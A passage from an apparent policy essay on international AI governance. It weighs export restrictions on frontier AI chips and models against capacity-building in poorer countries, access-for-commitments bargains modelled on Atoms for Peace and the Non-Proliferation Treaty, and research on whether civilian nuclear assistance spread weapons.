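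Cyberattacks are a more mixed case. Hendrycks and colleagues point to "patch lag", the time between the release of a repair and its installation, which can last years in power and water systems. Some of these systems cannot stop for an update, some work only with old software, and some run programs whose makers have gone out of business. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can hold up better. The hospital's operating system receives regular repairs, but its records program may not. Patch lag is partly due to a lack of staff and money, which capacity-building can provide. It is therefore a stronger reason to restrict models that find software flaws while capacity-building goes on than to think capacity-building is hopeless.

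Hendrycks and colleagues limit their argument for restriction to catastrophic technologies that favour attack, and say that technologies that favour defence should spread widely. Their dispute with supporters of development is therefore partly about which technologies belong in which group. A vaccine-design tool and a flaw-finding model may belong in different groups.

Restriction is also easier to reverse than release. A government that withholds a model can approve it a year later, having lost a year of benefits, but a developer that publishes one cannot get the copies back. This is a reason to wait when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, though it doesn't settle how long. Waiting also does irreversible harm if patients die for lack of a good diagnostic tool.

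### What a leaky restriction can buy

Most of these measures can be useful without working perfectly, because even a few months' delay gives defenders time to prepare. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution to malicious use. They want governments to use the time to strengthen critical infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, and they expect more political support for these steps once AI is prominent and raising economic growth.

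The strongest published case for restriction is therefore compatible with much of what the development school wants, because it implies that countries need resilience as well as restriction. But poorer countries may be less able to use the time that restriction provides. A rich country can fill a warehouse with masks in six months, while a low-income country may spend that long finding the money. If nobody helps it, the delay protects its hospitals only until the restriction fails.

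### How the American chip rules work

American chip controls come closer to compute security than any other instrument in use. Until November 2026, they depended mainly on where the chips were going and where the buyer was headquartered. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that sellers needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to sell anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company could not avoid the rule by buying through a European subsidiary, but it could still rent chips owned by others.

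The Biden administration tried much broader controls in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies faced few limits, countries under arms embargoes were largely shut out, and most of the world was in a middle tier with quotas on how much computing power it could import. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes how the rule softened the licence requirement with exceptions and a scheme for approving data centres in advance.

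A worldwide system makes sense if the worry is smuggling, because chips can reach a forbidden buyer through almost any country. Quotas are harder to justify as a measure against smuggling, because they limit how many chips a country may have even if its government can account for every one. They also help keep the largest computing centres in the United States and allied countries. The rule thus served two aims, and its supporters did not have to distinguish between them.

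Nobody can say how well the rule would have worked. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The replacement regulation states that the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The November 2026 rule closes the rental route without going back to worldwide licensing. It limits computing for companies from embargoed countries to 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips at full power, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited by The Vanguard USA. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the government counts linked data centres together, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by splitting its work among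 them. A data centre that already has its chips may need permission if it later takes on a customer from an embargoed country. If a data centre's operator will not say who its customers are, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

As written, the rule does much more to slow a rival's AI industry than to stop the small groups discussed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A criminal gang that rents twenty chips to run a stolen model falls far below the limit, while a Chinese company that wants to train large models does not. Still, officials do not seem to have been trying to stop all Chinese business use, since the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products to shoppers.

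The new licence requirement for five countries, including Brazil and Malaysia, has a clearer connection to smuggling. According to the rule, these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters are exempt there, though Katten notes that they must report every month. The exemption lets an American cloud company in Malaysia import chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. One could defend this difference by arguing that Washington can punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. The government was accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so some of this could change.

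### Pax Silica

Controls on goods that cross several borders need help from other governments. The United States has sought it through Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply of what AI requires, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. India signed in February 2026, and the European Union followed on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August there were 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, an American technology policy institute. A separate statement on widening access to AI had 35 signatories.

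Much of Pax Silica's founding declaration concerns investment. Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies* reported that members intended to pursue joint ventures and build trusted systems, including fibre-optic cables, data centres and AI models. The restrictive part is a promise to protect sensitive technologies from undue access or control by "countries of concern", and each government decides what that requires.

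Ten members, all seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, went further on 15 November 2026 with the San Francisco Declaration. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines sensitive technologies to include goods, software and knowledge that would give hostile actors who captured them a military or intelligence advantage, or "undue economic leverage" over the members. The definition therefore covers commercial rivals as well as dangerous actors, since a dominant competitor might gain economic leverage over Japan but terrorists with a pathogen-design model would not.

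The declaration reaffirms cooperation on enforcing each member's own policies and proposes five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. It doesn't set a common list of forbidden buyers or promise any member a supply of chips. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* said the declaration should be judged by whether partners' access to chips, minerals and energy infrastructure changed in practice. The early signs were mixed at best. BIS dated its announcement of the new chip rule 15 November, the day the declaration was signed. The rule requires licences for chips going to two signatories, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain companies. Holland & Knight warned that it would also disrupt chip designers in Israel that lacked prior approval.

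China's Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), called Pax Silica an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain. By late 2026, however, the group had done little to share technology among its members or withhold it from others, as an exclusive bloc would. National export rules restricted access instead, including for some members. The criticism may become more accurate if the working groups agree on common controls.

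Joining also has downsides at home. The Philippines planned a 4,000-acre industrial centre under the initiative, beginning in an area where the possible displacement of farming and fishing communities was already controversial. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) reported that officials expected to sign the framework agreement before the end of the year, despite protests.

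### Denying dangerous actors and keeping a lead

A government can restrict AI to keep it from people who would use it for mass harm, or to stay ahead of other countries. The same export licence can serve both aims, so officials often present them together. When reporters asked about the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, a State Department representative said that American "technology dominance" and protecting critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive", according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). The two aims are compatible, but an argument for one might not support the other.

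The case for denying AI to some actors rests on the claim that they ignore threats. This claim does not apply to China in the same way, because Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the threat of sabotage can deter a great power. They reject an American attempt to monopolise advanced AI, and expect that China would resist one by force if necessary. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure nuclear and chemical materials in Russia, since neither country would gain if terrorists obtained them. They propose urging China to guard its AI chips for the same reason. A policy meant to leave China with as few chips as possible would make that request harder for China to accept.

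The paper does not fully separate the two aims. Its example of smuggling is a company in Singapore that illegally sends chips to China, which is not a small pariah state. It also argues that Western countries should stay at the forefront of AI, though mainly by building chip factories and attracting scientists, which strengthens one country without taking anything away from hospitals in another.

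Keeping a lead in AI sometimes requires selling more chips abroad. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, defended sales of some Nvidia chips to China as part of a plan to maintain US leadership. Someone concerned only with dangerous actors would judge such a sale by where the chips might end up and care much less about which country's industry profited.

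One safety argument for keeping one country well ahead in AI is that it can take time over safeguards and has fewer developers to watch. Barnett and Scher recognise these advantages in a scenario where the US government races to control advanced AI. In their judgement, the risk of misuse in that scenario is low, but the risks of war, of losing control of AI and of lasting authoritarian rule are high. They therefore favour building the means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, including in the United States.

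Developing countries mostly object to policies that preserve a lead. Javed (2025), in *Why Trump's New AI Action Plan Spells Trouble for the Global South*, criticises an American plan that reserved AI exports for "allies and partners" while trying to block Chinese alternatives. Other countries could lose both American and Chinese suppliers. Allies and partners might feel forced to support American policies, because building up AI takes years and a supplier can cut it off at once. Okolo likewise objected to the Diffusion Rule's quotas. These objections do not justify letting terrorists have a model that designs pathogens.

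Even a narrow ban, covering only the publication of the most dangerous model weights, would leave virologists in poorer countries dependent on a foreign company to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. A scientist in Nairobi might wait longer for approval than one in Boston, or never receive it. Supporters of restriction could answer this objection by proposing that local institutions vouch for their researchers, which would require institutions able to check them.

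## The case for trading access for commitments

A virologist in Nairobi has little to offer the American company that decides whether she may use its most capable model, but her government could ask for guaranteed access in return for commitments. It could promise to check who works in the country's laboratories, stop importers from reselling chips, and prosecute people who misuse a model. Under such a conditional bargain, a country gets the benefits of a technology if it promises not to misuse it and accepts checks. Many proposals for a bargain over AI borrow from the history of nuclear energy.

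### The nuclear bargain

In 1946 the United States proposed handing all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concluded that Moscow saw the proposal as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

President Dwight Eisenhower asked for much less in his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953). He told the United Nations General Assembly that several countries' knowledge of nuclear weapons "will eventually be shared by others, possibly all others". He proposed that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, contribute uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to a new agency, which would guard the material and allocate it to medicine, farming and, above all, electricity for regions short of power.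 The first contributions would be small. Eisenhower thought it an advantage that governments could start without agreeing on worldwide inspection, which he expected to cause suspicion.

Eisenhower did not ask the receiving countries to give anything up; their commitments came later. The United Nations approved the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and it began work the next year, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the agency's statute requires it both to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance serves no military purpose.

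The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, explicitly traded access for commitments. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promised not to help others get one. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards. These are inspections and accounting that check whether anyone has diverted civilian material to weapons. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The treaty committed its members to negotiate on disarmament, but set no deadline.

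The two sides could not check each other equally well. Inspectors can count nuclear material against fixed quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (Peace Research Center Prague, 2024). But no inspector checks whether the suppliers have shared enough technology or negotiated sincerely about disarmament.

If a country breaks its safeguards agreement, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can report it to the UN Security Council, suspend assistance and ask for materials back. Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. A member can still leave the treaty on three months' notice, and its engineers would keep the knowledge they had gained.

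Belfield counted 178 of the 193 UN member states as members of the International Atomic Energy Agency, so the offer of access to nuclear technology has wide appeal. But joining the agency does not require a state to renounce nuclear weapons, since India and Pakistan are members and have them. The exchange of technology may not have been enough to produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to one work in Hatz's review, the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

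### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) applies this model to AI. O'Keefe, a former OpenAI employee, proposed that the United States and its democratic allies form a group open to most states willing to accept three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share its benefits, and together keep the most dangerous systems away from non-members.

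The states that gain most from AI would have to contribute, and recipients could choose the help that suited them, such as subsidised use of models, help with adapting models to local needs, computing power reserved for running them, training for their staff, or cash. O'Keefe wanted recipients to help design the scheme from the start, partly because many people in the Global South think the IAEA's sharing programmes have fallen short. He also expected China to offer technology with fewer conditions.

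A central organisation would set safety standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would evaluate one another, and powerful members would use their intelligence services to look for violations. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and software. O'Keefe thought this threat credible because companies in the United States and allied countries supplied more than 90 per cent of the value in the chip supply chain.

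These terms would require little of the low-income country with the hospital. It has no frontier developer to regulate, and O'Keefe would leave models without dangerous capabilities to each state's own policy. In return, it could gain access to a model that finds the flaws in the hospital's records program. But the supplier would get less from this country than from Malaysia, which has data centres to inspect and a port smugglers can use to ship chips. A bargain based purely on leverage would therefore offer the most to countries that could cause trouble, and the poorest could get little unless the sharing also had a humanitarian purpose.

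### An agency and a treaty for chips

Belfield's proposal copies the nuclear institutions more closely. An International AI Agency would write safeguards for training frontier models, monitor compliance, and promote research and access. Access could include skills training, computing infrastructure and joint projects for public benefit. A separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on Article III of the nuclear treaty, would forbid members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

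A country that broke the safeguards would keep the chips it had but could not import more until it complied again. Belfield expects this to hurt because new generations of chips soon make the old ones uncompetitive. His reasoning applies to a company trying to train a frontier model, but less to a government that only wants to run an existing one, since older chips can do that for years.

Belfield compares his agency with a proposed International AI Organisation based on the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and money laundering. That organisation would mainly certify whole countries, whereas Belfield's agency would monitor companies and data centres and might inspect them itself. Certification would suit a country that has a competent regulator but few large data centres, while inspection would reveal more about a country with strict but unenforced laws.

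Belfield also answers three common criticisms of an IAEA for AI. Some critics say governments disagree about AI's risks, and he replies that testing new models will produce evidence. Others say software is intangible, and he replies that training a frontier model takes enormous, visible data centres. He also disputes the criticism that the IAEA has failed, since most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. His reply about data centres is the most vulnerable. He says himself that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or spreading training over many sites, reduced the need for huge data centres.

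He accepts that his agreement, like the nuclear treaty, could look like an unfair division between countries that are allowed a powerful technology and countries that are not. China would probably not join at first. He responds that his agreement would offer China a way to regain access to advanced chips, which existing American controls do not.

At least one draft treaty ties its benefits to conduct less closely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have its members work "in good-faith" towards distributing AI's benefits globally. The draft article specifies no amount, recipient or date, so a poor country would not know what it would receive by signing. The next article is much more specific about duties to report dangerous AI development and suspected violations.

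### What to share, and for whose sake

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe several options rather than proposing a treaty. Countries could share the resources for developing AI (such as computing power, data and skilled people), access to finished models, or part of the money that AI earns. GovAI, the research centre that published the paper, says in a summary that money gives recipients the most flexibility but may not give them any part in developing AI.

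Dennis and colleagues identify three motives for sharing AI's benefits. Some people want poorer countries to grow, some want them to control their own technology, and frontier AI states may want allies, markets or support for safety rules. Only the third motive requires a bargain. Governments may all gain from common safety standards, yet each may be tempted to ignore them to help its own industry. Making benefits depend on compliance gives governments a reason to cooperate. Dennis and colleagues leave the penalty for noncompliance to whoever designs the arrangement, but the obvious one is to withhold the benefits.

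These motives can conflict. A supplier might forbid the recipient to develop competing models, or require it to use the supplier's cloud service. Either condition could strengthen the supplier's alliances while preventing the recipient from building its own industry. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) wanted safeguards to keep data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia from helping those countries overtake the United States in AI. It also recommended that the United States support useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing. A farmer might benefit just as much from these applications, but they would not give a minister the national AI industry he wanted.

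Sharing access can also be redundant. A government will not accept inspections in exchange for something its citizens can already buy, and in January 2025 OpenAI excluded only seven UN member states and parts of Ukraine from ChatGPT. But customers could not get access to Mythos Preview just by paying, so suppliers now have more to bargain with.

In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) define benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Their framework combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. They also set out what Global Majority countries need in place before they can benefit.

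The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) for the summit that India hosted in February 2026. The paper proposed a shared public infrastructure of models and datasets in many languages, with an Indian supercomputing centre as its first hub. Partner countries would get computing credits and training. Companies could pool patents on important AI techniques, as drug makers have done with some medicines. The summit's final declaration would commit its signatories to open-weight models and responsible licensing.

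A summit declaration usually has no legal penalties, so a government that ignored this one would risk little more than embarrassment. Open-weight models also give the provider little leverage, because it cannot withdraw them if a recipient breaks its commitments. They suit ordinary uses, such as a tool that gives farming advice in Yoruba, where there is little reason to withdraw them. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) credits the summit with drawing attention to fairer access to AI, but that is much less than an enforceable exchange.

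### Nothing quite like weapons-grade material

An inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Most reactor fuel contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons-grade material contains about 90 per cent. The same AI chip, however, can run either a crop model or an attack tool. In a forum post on adapting Atoms for Peace, Hatz and a co-author argue that AI has no obvious equivalent to enrichment level, which makes it hard to separate the benefits a bargain should offer from the uses it should forbid.

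AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) takes the objection further. AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology and is harder to withhold than plutonium. It also adds to a country's power gradually, whereas even one crude nuclear bomb changes a country's position at once. The article describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. If open-weight models are good enough for most business, military and criminal purposes, governments have less reason to accumulate restricted chips, and therefore less reason to sign a treaty to get them.

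Belfield would draw the line by the amount of computing used to train a model, with extra scrutiny starting at 10²⁶ operations. He defends this as a rough guide, since developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. The Peace Research Center Prague objected that any such threshold goes out of date as better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. A training threshold would also miss a smaller model that is good at finding software flaws.

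Hatz and her co-author prefer "if-then commitments", under which developers could continue unless tests showed that a model had reached a dangerous capability agreed in advance, such as giving expert help with making a pathogen. This targets the danger more directly and works best where few legitimate users need the capability. It works less well for cybersecurity, because the hospital's software firm needs the same skill that an agreement would restrict. An agreement would have to specify which users could have that skill, as well as which models had it.

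Governments would also have to agree on what was dangerous enough to restrict. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought the catastrophic risks of AI were uncertain and changing, whereas those of nuclear weapons were comparatively well understood. AI Frontiers therefore recommends standards for particular uses of AI, through bodies like those that oversee aviation and medicines. Such standards could make a diagnostic tool safer, but a criminal gang that had downloaded a model would ignore them.

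In her review, Hatz replies that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it also helps to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study nuclear history but a weaker reason to copy the treaty.

### What inspectors could see

Even with an agreed line, inspectors would struggle to show that a model was on the safe side of it. Hatz and her co-author say that reliably verifying the safety of advanced AI is currently very difficult. One response, from a work in Hatz's review, is to focus on hardware. Besides chip records and inspections like those Hendrycks and colleagues want, Belfield suggests sending chips coded challenges that they can complete in time only if they are not running other work. An auditor could then detect a large undeclared training run without learning what the computers were calculating.

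These methods can show where chips are and whether they are in use, but not how a finished model will behave. They also cannot find copies of a model's weights, and Hatz's review finds no direct nuclear parallel to this problem. O'Keefe admits that nobody knows whether adequate monitoring is possible at a cost that countries would accept. Nuclear inspection also took time to develop. The IAEA adopted its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

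Foreign inspectors would have little to check in a country that only uses models over the internet, because the developer can see its requests. They would have much more to check in a country that receives chips or weights. The hardest inspections would be in the frontier states. O'Keefe's plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. He concedes that governments may go easy on their leading companies or build advanced systems of their own.

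### Whether the leader would keep its word

Suppose a developing country keeps its side of the bargain for ten years, enforcing export rules and giving up its own frontier ambitions. It must then trust the leading AI state to keep sharing. Hatz and her co-author doubt that a country under intense competition can credibly commit to putting safety first. The same pressure could undermine a promise to share.

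Recent American policy does not inspire confidence, because it shows how quickly a supplier's terms can change. The United States dropped its January 2025 chip rule within four months, and in June 2026 it imposed and lifted an order on Anthropic's models within three weeks. Neither measure broke a sharing agreement.

Governments can make such promises more reliable by exchanging benefits and commitments in small steps, so that neither side risks much at once, or by agreeing on penalties in advance. They can also pay early. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. A future president could stop contributing to such a fund, but would find it harder to take back money already in it. These methods would fail if AI made one country so powerful that no penalty could hurt it.

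Dennis and colleagues argue that a credible promise to share the gains from AI could also make its development less of a race, because a country that expects a share loses less by coming second. But they cite models of competition in which sharing the technology itself narrows the gap and tempts the country behind to race when it otherwise would not have. This is a reason to offer a competitor money or finished products before offering it the means to build its own.

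### Access or dependence

If a supplier can withdraw access, the recipient may become dependent without becoming more capable. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around promised benefits could be worse off than before if the supplier reneges. A ministry that uses a subsidised foreign model to run its clinics might lay off its own programmers, then lose access to the model in a trade dispute.

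In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) think benefit-sharing will most likely give the United States and China more power. Governments in the Global Majority would have to choose between two suppliers, each using AI much as donors use foreign aid. Wiaterek and Snoeij cite disappointing precedents. Countries that supply genetic samples for research usually don't receive the resulting benefits, such as products for use in a pandemic. The UN called for space exploration to benefit everyone, but most poorer countries have been left behind. Both writers later helped write the Oxford framework, so they are criticizing how countries share benefits rather than the idea of sharing them.

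O'Keefe sees the same difficulty from the supplier's side, and worries that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the chips or weights it had received. He therefore wants benefits that empower recipients but are also "robust to their defection". For the most powerful technology, these aims conflict. Features that protect the supplier, such as remote access, expiring licences or chips that need regular permission to run, also leave the recipient dependent.

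One way to ease the conflict is to limit who can cut off access. O'Keefe suggests procedures to restrain the more powerful members from acting alone. A vote by several governments would have taken longer than the June 2026 order. That delay would protect recipients, but it could also hold up an urgent response to misuse. Another way is to share ownership, although a shared facility would still need someone to sell it chips. Third World Network reports that civil society coalitions want "a global facility for public compute", a network of research centres that scientists from developing countries could use.

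Recipients may also have more bargaining power than the nuclear comparison suggests. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025, could seek both frontier models and the means to build its own. Most countries lack a market that large, though a regional group might have one. Even on fair terms, access alone would not be enough. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), any organization that shares access would also have to support education, infrastructure and local businesses, at substantial cost.

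### Help as part of the price

In O'Keefe's plan, development and restriction depend on each other. Sharing compensates countries for the burden of regulation, and export controls stop outsiders from undermining the countries that regulate. Few governments would accept inspections to get chips that anyone could buy without conditions, and a country with no AI industry would have little reason to help enforce the controls if members shared nothing. Capacity-building cannot replace restriction in such a bargain because it is part of what countries receive for accepting restriction.

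A country also needs trained inspectors before it can keep its promises, so the training would have to come before the country had fully earned it.

But making all help conditional would be a mistake. If the hospital's government refused to sign, withholding a repair to the records program would punish patients and leave attackers a way into other networks. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States shares data on satellites even with China, because a collision in orbit could harm everyone. They suggest starting now with low-risk help such as basic digital infrastructure. The case for a bargain is stronger for chips, advanced models and other help that a recipient could turn against others.

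Trading that kind of help for commitments reduces danger only if the commitments lower it by more than the added capability raises it. Hatz and her co-author credit Atoms for Peace with helping to create the IAEA and norms of nuclear cooperation, but also say the program sped up the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases.

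## Whether sharing civilian nuclear technology spread the bomb

From the 1950s onwards, the United States and other suppliers helped dozens of countries train physicists, build reactors and find uranium. Researchers disagree about whether the countries that received this help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, largely because they counted different kinds of help. Comparing their findings shows which kinds were associated with the spread of weapons, which can inform decisions about how to share AI.

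In 1963 President John Kennedy warned that as many as twenty-five more states might get nuclear weapons within a decade. Earlier that year the US Defense Department had predicted only eight more, for a total of twelve. Nine countries have them today (Knox and Squassoni 2021), and several others gave up secret programmes. Civilian technology spread much further, with 31 countries running nuclear energy programmes by 2017, according to Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Sharing civilian technology did not give the bomb to every country that received it, but it may have helped a few get weapons they would otherwise have gone without.

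A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The same plant can enrich uranium for reactors or weapons. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a running reactor, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing are both parts of the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel. A country that buys its fuel abroad can run power reactors without enrichment or reprocessing plants. Nuclear help can therefore range from a course in radiation medicine to most of what a weapons programme needs.

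### Cooperation agreements

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 in which one country agreed to supply another with nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to acquire a bomb. The link was strongest for countries that also faced security threats.

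The likely reason is that a country that already has trained physicists and a reactor can build a bomb for less money, so a leader who would once have dismissed the idea may try it. This would also explain why threats matter, since a government with no use for a bomb has little reason to build one even if it becomes cheaper.

Fuhrmann found the same pattern for help that suppliers usually consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. He supported the statistics with short histories of the Indian and Pakistani programmes, and concluded that "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist. This is a serious challenge to capacity-building, because training is its mildest form and most supporters of restrictions on AI would allow it without much worry.

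But a signed agreement does not mean that any help was delivered. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but had not begun building a power reactor by 2003. Some of them may have received training or a research reactor instead, and others very little. An agreement can also show that a government was interested in nuclear technology before any help arrived.

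Suppliers also choose whom to help. In a separate study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that suppliers favour allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, other democracies. A government that shares an enemy with its supplier may want a bomb because of that enemy, while an ally that can rely on the supplier's nuclear weapons may want one less strongly. The choice of recipients could therefore make help look more or less dangerous than it was.

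### Enrichment, reprocessing and bomb designs

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a much narrower kind of help, "sensitive" assistance, which includes bomb designs and technology for enrichment and reprocessing. He identified six suppliers and twelve recipients, and found that these transfers were an important factor in which countries got the bomb. He also found that countries able to make weapons, whether through foreign help or their own industry, were more likely to do so.

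Kroenig (2010) gives Israel as one example in *Exporting the Bomb*. He writes that France gave Israel sensitive nuclear assistance from 1959 to 1965, and that observers widely believe Israel had built its first weapon by 1967. The timing makes it plausible that the help mattered, but does not show whether Israel would have failed without it or only taken longer.

Kroenig's result is less surprising than Fuhrmann's. A government that accepts a bomb design has probably already decided to build a bomb, and its supplier probably knows this. The transfer is then almost part of the weapons programme, so the result is little help in judging whether supplying a power station or a training course is dangerous. It does identify the technology that suppliers have most reason to withhold. The estimate also rests on only twelve recipients, so judging one or two of them differently could noticeably change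 it.

### The IAEA's own projects

Fuhrmann studied agreements covering many kinds of help, while Kroenig studied only the most dangerous transfers. Miller reports that Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that countries receiving technical help with the fuel cycle from the IAEA were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. The IAEA may therefore have made weapons programmes more likely, even though it is supposed to keep its help away from military uses.

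Uranium mining is one way that sharing civilian nuclear technology could spread the bomb. A geologist who can find ore for a power reactor can also find it for a bomb. Ore from a country's own mines is especially useful to a weapons programme, because no foreign supplier can attach conditions to it or threaten to stop delivery.

One objection is that the ambition may have come before the help. A government that has secretly decided to build a bomb has every reason to ask the agency for fuel-cycle projects, and in that case the projects result from the decision. Researchers can test which came first by comparing the help a country received in one year with what it did in a later year, or by checking whether countries that already had weapons programmes went on to receive more help. Evidence that the help came first weakens the objection but does not rule it out, because a minister may plan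 a bomb for years before taking any step that a researcher can date.

### Power reactors

Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, studied countries that were building or operating reactors to generate electricity. He left out research reactors, which countries use for training, experiments and making isotopes, because many countries that have one never produce nuclear power. He counted a country as pursuing weapons if it took an important step towards them, such as a cabinet-level political decision.

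Twenty-eight countries had a nuclear energy programme between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued the bomb. Of the seventeen that pursued it from 1954 onwards, ten had an energy programme at some point during that pursuit, but only five had started the energy programme first: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Iran is a doubtful case, because it had suspended work on its reactor when its weapons programme began. Only Argentina had an operating reactor before it began pursuing the bomb, and scholars disagree about whether it really wanted a bomb.

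Miller then compared how often countries started weapons programmes from 1954 to 2000. The annual rate was 0.51 per cent for countries with a power reactor in operation or under construction, and 0.20 per cent for other countries. If energy programmes made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten (p = 0.10). When Miller counted only reactors in operation, the rate was lower for countries that had one (0.17 per cent) than for those that did not (0.25 per cent).

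Green's main point in *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons* is the higher rate. Green, who edits the newsletter Nuclear Monitor, says Miller plays down the finding that the raw rate was more than twice as high in countries with energy programmes. He calls this finding statistically significant, but it is significant only by a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent. He is right, though, that a country can learn a great deal while building a reactor, so including reactors under construction gives a fuller picture.

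Both comparisons depend on too few events to base a policy on. Miller's percentages imply about four new weapons programmes in 780 country-years with an energy programme, and about eleven in 5,418 without one. One fewer weapons programme in the first group would have lowered its rate from 0.51 to 0.38 per cent. The lower figure for operating reactors implies a single new weapons programme.

Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which itself makes a bomb easier to build. Miller therefore estimated nine statistical models, using three definitions of an energy programme and three sets of controls for other differences between countries. In seven models, countries with energy programmes were less likely to pursue weapons, but the effect was not statistically significant in any of the nine.

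Under the broadest definition, countries with energy programmes had 40 per cent higher odds of pursuing weapons in a given year, after controlling for wealth and industry, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven in the same model. Miller admits that his tests have limited power to detect an effect, since both energy programmes and weapons programmes are rare. He is right that the evidence does not show a large effect, but it is weaker evidence that there was no effect at all.

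He also compared how often countries succeeded once they had started a weapons programme. Four of the nine with an energy programme acquired a bomb, compared with three of the eight without one. The second group includes North Korea, where an international consortium briefly worked on power reactors in the early 2000s but stopped before the country acquired a bomb in 2006. Counting North Korea as having an energy programme changes the success rates to 50 per cent with one and about 29 per cent without. Another researcher's list of weapons programmes gives countries without energy programmes the higher success rate, 60 per cent against 50. With so few countries, classifying one differently can reverse the result.

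### Suspicion and dependence

Most countries that had reactors did not build a bomb, even if reactors made it technically easier. Miller proposes two explanations. An energy programme attracts attention from foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors, so a weapons programme alongside it is harder to hide. The energy programme also depends on foreign fuel and equipment, so sanctions would do more damage.

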